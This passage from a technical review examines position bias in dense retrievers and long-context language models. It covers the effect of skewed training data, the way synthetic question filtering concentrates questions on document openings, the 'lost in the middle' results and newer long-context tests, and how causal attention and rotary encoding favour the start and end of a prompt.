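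Position alone can't separate documents, because every document has a beginning. It helps if the document vector mostly describes the part the questions are about. As a simplified example, suppose each third of a document has its own vector, the three vectors are at right angles, and the document vector is their weighted sum. A question about the beginning points in the same direction as the first third. Its similarity to the document is 1/√3, or 0.58, if the weights are equal, and 1 if all the weight is on the first third.

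If every training question is about the beginning, the model therefore achieves a higher similarity by ignoring the rest of the document. If the questions are evenly spread, ignoring the rest gives a similarity of 1 on a third of them and 0 on the others, an average of 0.33. Equal weights do better, giving 0.58 on all of them. The example also suggests that a balanced retriever should do worse on beginnings than one that specializes in them, because its single vector has to cover the whole document.

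Yu and colleagues present the shortcut account as a hypothesis, and one of their controls supports it. They retrained BERT with its position vectors set to zero. The beginning-trained and end-trained versions lost almost all of their directional preference but could still retrieve, with nDCG@10 between 0.39 and 0.47. BERT evidently needs some way to tell early tokens from late ones to learn the preference. TinyLlama-NoPE learned it too, probably because a decoder reads in one direction, which already gives it the order of the tokens.

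### The preference follows the training data

All eight models retrieved best when the answer was near the position they had been trained on. On SQuAD-PosQ, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on answers in the first 100 characters after training on answers at the beginning of texts, but 0.415 after training on answers at the end. On answers after the first 500 characters, it scored 0.407 with beginning-trained weights and 0.702 with end-trained weights.

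The researchers repeated this with three fresh draws of training examples. The table gives Qwen3-0.6B's average nDCG@10 by where the answer starts, in characters.

| Training questions | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.574 | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.399 |
| Middles | 0.549 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.514 |
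| Ends | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.663 | 0.704 |
| Balanced | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.630 |

The balanced retriever scores 0.07 below the beginning-trained one on the earliest answers, as expected, but 0.23 above it on the latest.

The next table gives the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI) on SQuAD-PosQ for each model and training set.

| Model | Beginnings | Middles | Ends | Balanced |
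|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

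Yu and colleagues report that balanced training cuts PSI by 57 to 87%. They measure this against whichever of the three skewed sets gave the model its highest PSI, which makes the cut look slightly larger. Answers in real training data are usually near the beginning, so the beginning-trained models are the more useful comparison, and against them the cut is still 52 to 87%. After balanced training, Qwen3-0.6B has a PSI of 0.068, close to the 0.059 of BM25, which ignores word order, so the model may have little position bias left.

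### Position or content?

The end of an article differs from its beginning in content as well as position, and questions about it may differ in style. A retriever trained on answers at the ends of articles might have learned to retrieve the kind of content that appears there.

To test this, the researchers ran versions of ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B on documents with the same evidence at the beginning, middle or end and the same two other parts around it. Moving the evidence changed the beginning-trained ModernBERT's nDCG@10 by up to 38 points out of 100 and the balanced version's by less than one. In the skewed versions of both models, position explained between 67% and 98% of the variation in scores. The lowest figure was for the beginning-trained Qwen3, where the content of the evidence explained another 28%.

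They also tested the Qwen3 retrievers on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. These retrievers had trained only on English questions from GPT-4o-mini. The version trained on answers at the beginning scored 0.639 on the earliest answers and 0.300 on the latest, while the version trained on answers at the end scored 0.351 on the earliest and 0.604 on the latest. A quirk in GPT-4o-mini's English questions can't easily explain this difference.

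The bias carries over to systems in which a language model answers questions from texts that a retriever finds. When the beginning-trained retriever supplied one passage per question, Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 52.3 on questions whose answers came early in the text and 28.9 on those whose answers came late. With the balanced retriever, it scored 47.5 and 45.4.

The direction of the bias in the rankings is mostly learned, though the models did not start out neutral. Before any retrieval training, removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3's document vector at least seven times as much as removing either of the other thirds. Training on answers at the beginning reversed this. After the same training, GPT-2-medium's rankings on SQuAD-PosQ favored early answers, but when the researchers moved evidence through MS MARCO documents, its similarity scores with the query were still highest when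 the evidence was at the very end.

### How far the result extends

Each skewed training set puts all of its evidence in one third of the document. This is an extreme case, as when Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on first-sentence answers. Nobody trained these retrievers on an intermediate mix, such as one with 70% of the evidence at the beginning, so the results show which direction of bias to expect from skewed data but not how much skew is needed to cause it.

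The models are also small. The retrievers that Zeng and colleagues tested have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on far more than 41,000 examples. Their designs are similar, so skewed data probably affects them too, but the effect could be weaker.

A third limit is the lack of hard negatives, which are wrong documents chosen because they resemble the query. Developers normally train retrievers with them, but Yu and colleagues used only the other documents in the batch. Most of those are about unrelated subjects, so a rough match of topic is often enough to pick out the right document. Hard negatives might force a retriever to read further. The researchers left them out because the retriever used to find them may favor some positions, which could add another bias. Hard negatives do not always prevent the problem, since Coelho and colleagues used them in fine-tuning and the bias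 still got worse.

### Standard tests favor the biased retrievers

The researchers next tested all 32 retrievers on three datasets from BEIR. FEVER asks for Wikipedia text that supports or refutes a claim, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. Where the annotations could be used to locate the evidence, it was heavily concentrated near the beginning of the text in FEVER and HotpotQA and more spread out in SciFact.

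The table gives nDCG@10 averaged over the eight models.

| Test | Beginnings | Middles | Ends | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |

On average, training on beginnings beats balanced training by 0.134 on FEVER and 0.054 on HotpotQA, but loses by 0.042 on SciFact. The beginning-trained version wins for all eight retrievers on both FEVER and HotpotQA, although Qwen3-0.6B's lead on HotpotQA is only 0.004. On SciFact, the balanced version wins for six of the eight.

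A developer comparing the two kinds of training would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the test. The SQuAD-PosQ average below weights each answer position equally.

| Model | SQuAD-PosQ, beginnings | SQuAD-PosQ, balanced | Three BEIR tests, beginnings | Three BEIR tests, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.438 | 0.487 | 0.334 | 0.229 |
| Longformer-base | 0.481 | 0.543 | 0.446 | 0.399 |
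| ModernBERT-base | 0.466 | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.404 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.490 | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.449 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.231 | 0.283 | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.359 | 0.465 | 0.401 | 0.356 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.362 | 0.462 | 0.271 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.546 | 0.655 | 0.564 | 0.561 |

Every model scores best on SQuAD-PosQ with balanced training, but only TinyLlama-NoPE also does so on the average of the three BEIR tests. Someone who checked only the BEIR scores would usually conclude that balanced data had made the retriever worse.

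Yu and colleagues conclude that standard scores partly reflect where the evidence lies. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it rests on only three datasets, which differ in other ways too. The two datasets where training on beginnings works best use Wikipedia, like the training data, while SciFact uses research abstracts. Wikipedia articles also name their subject at the start, so a retriever that reads only openings can often match a claim about a person to that person's article, wherever the evidence is, just as FirstP could often recognize a long document by its first 512 tokens. Such matches may explain some of the lead on FEVER.

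Separate scores for early and late evidence within FEVER would help to explain why beginning-trained retrievers lead on it. If they also led on late evidence, the openings would be helping them to identify the article. The published BEIR scores are totals for each dataset, so the question remains open. Either way, the lead is real for texts like FEVER's but does not show better retrieval in general.

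The skew in HotpotQA may come partly from how it was made. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that its human-written questions tend to be about the beginning of the text, and attributed this to the labeling process, in which crowdworkers read the paragraphs before writing. *Where is the answer?* (2024) describes the same skew in a set of questions about films and notes that it can arise even when people write questions for a whole document rather than sentence by sentence.

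### Why the surviving questions were mostly about beginnings

Machine-written questions don't necessarily avoid this, even though a developer can ask for any position. Yu and colleagues asked for all three positions equally, but 70% of the questions that passed the check were about beginnings. That share rose as they required a larger margin from the re-rankers.

| Required margin | Questions left | Beginning | Middle | End |
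|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,002,161 | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 1,385,322 | 54% | 21% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 869,738 | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 481,236 | 70% | 13% | 17% |

If GPT-4o-mini wrote about 983,000 questions for each part, a third of the total, 34% of those about beginnings passed the final check, compared with 6% for middles and 8% for ends. The imbalance would then have appeared during checking. The re-rankers may have caused it, or GPT-4o-mini may have written worse questions about later parts, since it was given the whole article and could have asked about facts that the opening also mentions.

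An audit suggests that the check rejected many good questions. A language model read each part separately and judged whether it contained the answer. Among the questions that passed, 90% had the answer in the intended part and nowhere else. Among the 945,845 questions for which at least one re-ranker preferred the wrong part, the same was true of 51%, or about 486,000 if the audited sample is typical. By the estimate above, only about 58,000 of the rejected questions were about beginnings, so at least 428,000 good questions about middles and ends would have failed the check, nearly as many as the total number that passed it.

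The re-rankers scored each part separately, so they can't have preferred beginnings for their position. A more likely reason is how articles are written. A question about the end of a biography usually names the person, and the full name appears in the opening, while later parts often say "he" or "she". The opening therefore gets a fairly high score for a question it can't answer, which shrinks the margin between it and the part that does answer it. Later parts don't compete in this way when the question is about the opening. The skew was strongest, at 75%, in the shortest articles, where a third of the text may be only 85 characters long, too little to make clear who or what it is about.

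Other ways of making questions give different results. Zeng and colleagues' PosIR questions were broadly spread across the document. Their check compares the whole document with a copy that lacks the answer. Both normally include the opening, so the name in it can't count against a question about the end. Zhang and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,024 questions each about Wikipedia paragraphs, with no instructions about position. These were also fairly evenly spread, with slightly fewer about the two ends of the paragraph. Chan and Chan instead found an excess at both ends, though they used whole documents, asked for security questions and had only three texts. Both studies used Llama-3.3, so the skew doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the model writing the questions.

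For synthetic benchmarks, this means that asking for balanced questions isn't enough, and that developers need to count positions again after every filter. ModernBERT-base shows what could happen otherwise. On FineWeb-PosQ, its beginning-trained version scores 0.780, 0.505 and 0.409 on the three parts, and its balanced version 0.649, 0.677 and 0.603. If the test had the same mix as the surviving questions, the totals would be

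- beginnings: 0.70 × 0.780 + 0.13 × 0.505 + 0.17 × 0.409 = 0.68
- balanced: 0.70 × 0.649 + 0.13 × 0.677 + 0.17 × 0.603 = 0.64

and the biased retriever would win. With equal shares, it loses by 0.56 to 0.64.

Discarding surplus questions about beginnings, as Yu and colleagues did, evens out the answer positions but does not correct for how the strict check selects questions. The few questions about middles and ends that pass it are probably those whose wording points most clearly to their part of the text, which may make their answers unusually easy to retrieve. A benchmark with even positions could therefore still make retrievers look better on late evidence than they are. A looser margin would keep more of the ordinary questions, but also more questions that another part of the document can answer. In the audit, 67% of questions with margins between 0 and 0.1 had their answer only in the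 intended part.

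## Large language models: where the evidence sits in a long prompt

Yu and colleagues' retrievers became biased because their training examples had the evidence in one part of the text. A large language model can answer questions about documents in its prompt without training on the benchmark, so it cannot learn from that training where the answers usually are. Several models from 2023 were strongly biased anyway. The bias is much smaller in most models from late 2025 and 2026, but some of them are still less accurate when the evidence is in the middle of a long prompt.

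### The 2023 experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google queries. The other passages, called distractors, were those a dense retriever ranked most relevant among passages without the answer. A 20-passage prompt was about 3,000 tokens long.

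The researchers changed the position of the answer passage in the prompt and kept everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained a correct answer when the prompt had 20 passages.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
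| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth. It then scored lower than with no passages at all, so the distractors must have made it miss some questions it could answer without them. This U-shaped pattern, with higher scores when the answer is near either end of the prompt, became known as "lost in the middle". The curve was much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, whose scores varied by less than 5 points, and LongChat-13B's score barely recovered when the answer was near the end.

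Search results usually list the best match first, so a model could have learned to favor the top of the list. To test this, the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. The curve remained, though it became slightly flatter. It also remained with random passages as distractors, which made the task easier.

In a simpler task, the prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to find the partner of a given identifier. The 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got 45.6% right at its worst position, but 100% when the prompt stated the identifier before the list as well as after it. If the identifier comes only after the list, the model can't use it to pick out the right pair while processing the list. Stating the question twice barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, however, so the question's placement can't be the main reason for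 the curve there.

### Newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the 20-document design in 2026 with 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions when it doesn't use extended reasoning. Extended reasoning nearly eliminates the bias.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
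|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English is about ten questions, which could be chance. Most of the models still did slightly better when the evidence was at either end of the prompt than when it was in the middle, so a slight U-shaped pattern probably remains.

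This test used random distractors, which are easier to rule out than the ones in the main 2023 experiment. The easier distractors probably don't explain the whole improvement, since the 2023 models also had a U-shaped curve with random distractors.

Tests with much longer prompts are usually needle-in-a-haystack tests, like FarRelevant. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, with the relevant sentence at 11 different positions. They found no notable effect of position, although accuracy fell as the prompts got longer. Their employer, Chroma, sells a text-retrieval database and so benefits if developers keep prompts short, but this gives them no obvious reason to play down position bias. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, likewise reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple factual questions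 accurately wherever the evidence is, even in prompts close to the model's maximum length.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) got more mixed results in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts at ten depths in text from Balzac's novels and varied the length of the prompt.

| Model | Longest prompt (tokens) | Accuracy on stated facts | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
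| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | Almost none |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99.4% | Almost none |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | Drop to about 80% at the midpoint |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 78.7% | U-shaped |

On questions that required an inference from the facts, Claude-4.5-haiku got only about half right when the facts were in the middle of the prompt. ChatGPT-5-mini's drop is weaker evidence because it appears at only one depth. Each depth has only ten prompts, one for each length, so two complete failures would be enough to lower the average to 80%.

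A weak spot in the middle isn't universal either. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they mostly favored the end. In long prompts, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy on questions about COBOL programs in 128,000-token prompts fell to 40% when the evidence was at the start. *Lost at the End* (2026) found mainly primacy bias in models that answer questions about images using retrieved text.

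### How causal attention favors the start

Most large language models are decoders. In each layer, a decoder updates a token's vector with a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, a step called attention. A causal mask excludes later tokens so that the model learns to predict the next token without seeing it.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token gives equal weight to everything it can see. In the first layer, the third token's vector becomes one-third of each token. In the second layer, it averages the three updated vectors, which already contain some of the first token: all of the first vector, half of the second and a third of the third. The first token's share is now

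(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61

and it keeps growing with each layer.

| Layer | Share of 1st token | Share of 2nd token | Share of 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In this example, the bias toward the first token comes from stacking layers, not from any single layer, because early tokens have more routes to the end of the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking biases deep networks toward earlier positions in this way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this structure as a one-way graph in which only the first token can send information to every other token.

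The example exaggerates the speed of the effect. Real attention weights depend on content, and each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it.

### How rotary encoding favors the end

The model sets attention weights by comparing a query vector from the token it is updating with a key vector from each token it can attend to. A larger dot product between the two vectors gives a larger weight. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The angle grows faster with position for some pairs than for others.

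If the query and key matched perfectly before the rotation, a pair that turns by θ radians per token contributes cos(θd) at a distance of d tokens. Take three equally important pairs with speeds of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Their average contribution is

- 1 at distance 0,
- 0.85 at distance 1,
- 0.23 at distance 10,
- 0.19 at distance 100.

The pairs are aligned at short distances and become less aligned at longer ones. The decline isn't perfectly smooth, and a strong match in content can outweigh it. In a typical prompt, the documents come first and the question last, so the last documents are closest to where the model writes its answer.

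Distance favors the end of the prompt within each layer, and the causal mask favors the start across many layers, so the middle benefits from neither. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, relative encodings such as rotary encodings only partly offset the advantage of early tokens.

### How well these causes explain the curve

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, also trace the bias to causal attention and position encoding, and change both. Their method lets documents attend to one another in both directions and orders them by how much attention they receive instead of by their place in the prompt. Prompt order then no longer affects the answer, and the models did better on several tasks without further training.

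State-space models such as Mamba offer another check because they have no attention. They read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested one Transformer and two Mamba models, each with just under 3 billion parameters, on 800 questions from the ten-document version of the 2023 experiment. The Transformer did 5 points better with the answer at the start than in the middle, while the Mamba models had no such advantage. All three did 7 to 11 points better with the answer at the end than in the middle.

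This fits the causal-mask explanation, but the models also differed in other ways. In a comparison of two more similar models, both 8-billion-parameter Mamba models, the one with some attention layers had a start advantage only 1.9 points larger, which could be chance. The wording and layout of the prompt mattered more. Stating the question before the documents as well as after them gave a state-space model a start advantage of 10 points, and a different template cut a Transformer's start advantage from 7 points to 0.5.

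The built-in causes therefore seem to create tendencies that other factors can strengthen or cancel. Although all three Llama 2 models that Liu and colleagues tested are decoders with rotary encoding, the smallest favored only the end, while the two larger ones favored both ends. Wang and colleagues note that nearly all leading models use causal attention and position encoding, yet several recent models have almost flat curves.

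### Fine-tuning can change the curve

Training is one of those other factors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out what an ideal model would learn from training prompts that contain one answer document among several distractors. Let rⱼ be the probability it gives to document j being the one with the answer. Then

log rⱼ = log πⱼ + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)] + c

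Here πⱼ is the position prior, the share of training prompts with the answer document in place j. F₁(xⱼ) is how likely an answer document is to look like document j, F₀ⱼ(xⱼ) is how likely a distractor in place j is to look like document j, and c is the same for every place.

The first term is the familiar effect of skewed answers. The second can favor one position even when answers are evenly spread. Suppose a prompt has two documents, and each contains the answer equally often. Distractors in first place look like plausible answers 50% of the time, and those in second place only 10% of the time. If both documents look plausible, the second is five times as likely to be the real one, so the ideal model chooses it 83% of the time. Prompts like this are easy to create by accident, because a retriever puts the most convincing distractors first.

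The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, on prompts with 20 documents. The table gives its accuracy on 452 other questions. Another language model judged the answers.

| Fine-tuning | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 |
| Distractors in retrieval order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Distractors shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 |

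Both kinds of fine-tuning removed the dip in the middle, but keeping the distractors in retrieval order lowered the model's score at the start by 9.5 points. Shuffling them avoided nearly all of that loss.

Ma and colleagues also trained models to give the same answers to shuffled prompts as they gave when they saw only the right document. Training on 2,300 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at its worst position from 58.8 to 69.5. In Vicuna-7B, the same method replaced the U-shape with a steady rise from 58.4 at the start to 73.9 at the end. Reducing the rotation between tokens flattened that rise, which is direct evidence that rotary distance caused it. But it deepened the U-shape in the model before this training, so distance alone doesn't explain the original curve.

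Other training sets can leave a model much more biased. In *LongCrafter* (2026), the effect of position on accuracy differed greatly between versions of the same base models trained on different collections of long texts. After training on one collection, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect wherever the evidence sat among 20 documents, but after training on another, its accuracy fell to about 40% as the evidence moved later. The collections also differ in content and kind of task, so this comparison doesn't show that skewed evidence positions caused the drop.

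### Do models that write their answers learn the first-sentence shortcut?

Ko and colleagues expected models that write their answers to be less affected by first-sentence training, but there seems to be no published test of this.

Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, which generates its answers, and several models that mark where the answer sits in the text, all on SQuAD. T5-Large did better on other datasets but relied on shortcuts just as much overall. However, they used all of SQuAD, which doesn't give BERT a visible first-sentence bias. They also tested two models without fine-tuning them. Flan-T5, whose more than 1,800 training tasks included SQuAD, relied on shortcuts little more than people did. T0, which had not been trained on SQuAD, relied on them more than the fine-tuned models did, so keeping a benchmark out of training doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid its shortcuts.

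The formula from Ma and colleagues gives a reason to doubt Ko and colleagues' expectation. If we apply it to the sentences of a passage instead of to documents, training only on answers in the first sentence sets the prior to 1 for that sentence and 0 for the rest. An ideal model would then ignore every later sentence, whether it selects its answer from the passage or generates it. But a model that finds the answer from the content could have almost as low a loss, and the formula doesn't show which solution training will reach.

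The nearest experimental evidence concerns whole documents. When Ma and colleagues put the answer only in the second half of the training prompts, Vicuna-7B developed a stronger preference for the end than under any other arrangement tested. Models that wrote out their reasoning showed a similar effect when Mishra and colleagues used math problems whose correct option was always A. Models can evidently learn a positional rule even when they write their answers, but nobody has shown how strongly this applies to sentences within a passage.

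### What a fixed position does to a score

A prompted model's position bias doesn't come from the benchmark's own training data, so a benchmark that always puts the evidence in one place can overstate or understate the model's ability. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5-Turbo led Claude-1.3 by 61.1 to 58.0 when scores were averaged over five answer positions. It would have led by 16 points if the answer had always been in the first of the 20 passages, and trailed by 3 if it had always been in the tenth.

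Where the evidence is placed matters much less for a model like GPT-5.2, at least on short documents with easy distractors. It could still change which of two models scores higher when they are only a point or two apart, and it matters more for small models and for some languages.

Counts of where the evidence lies in popular long-context benchmarks are hard to find. *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) criticizes LongBench, a widely used collection, using an example in which all the evidence is in the first passage, but one example can't show how common this is. *NovelQA* (2024) reports accuracy by position for questions about whole novels. Models did worse when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens, but its relative position in the novel made little difference.

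Behera and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of scores across positions, with the same questions and distractors at each one, and trying more than one prompt layout. These results still may not predict how a complete search system performs. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research that found position bias had only a marginal effect in practical systems, where misleading passages also occupy the favored positions.

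Tests that move a single passage through the prompt can't show how accuracy varies on questions that need evidence from several places. *DocScope* (2026) found no clear link between accuracy and the average position of the evidence in long documents, but accuracy tended to fall when the pages containing the evidence were farther apart.
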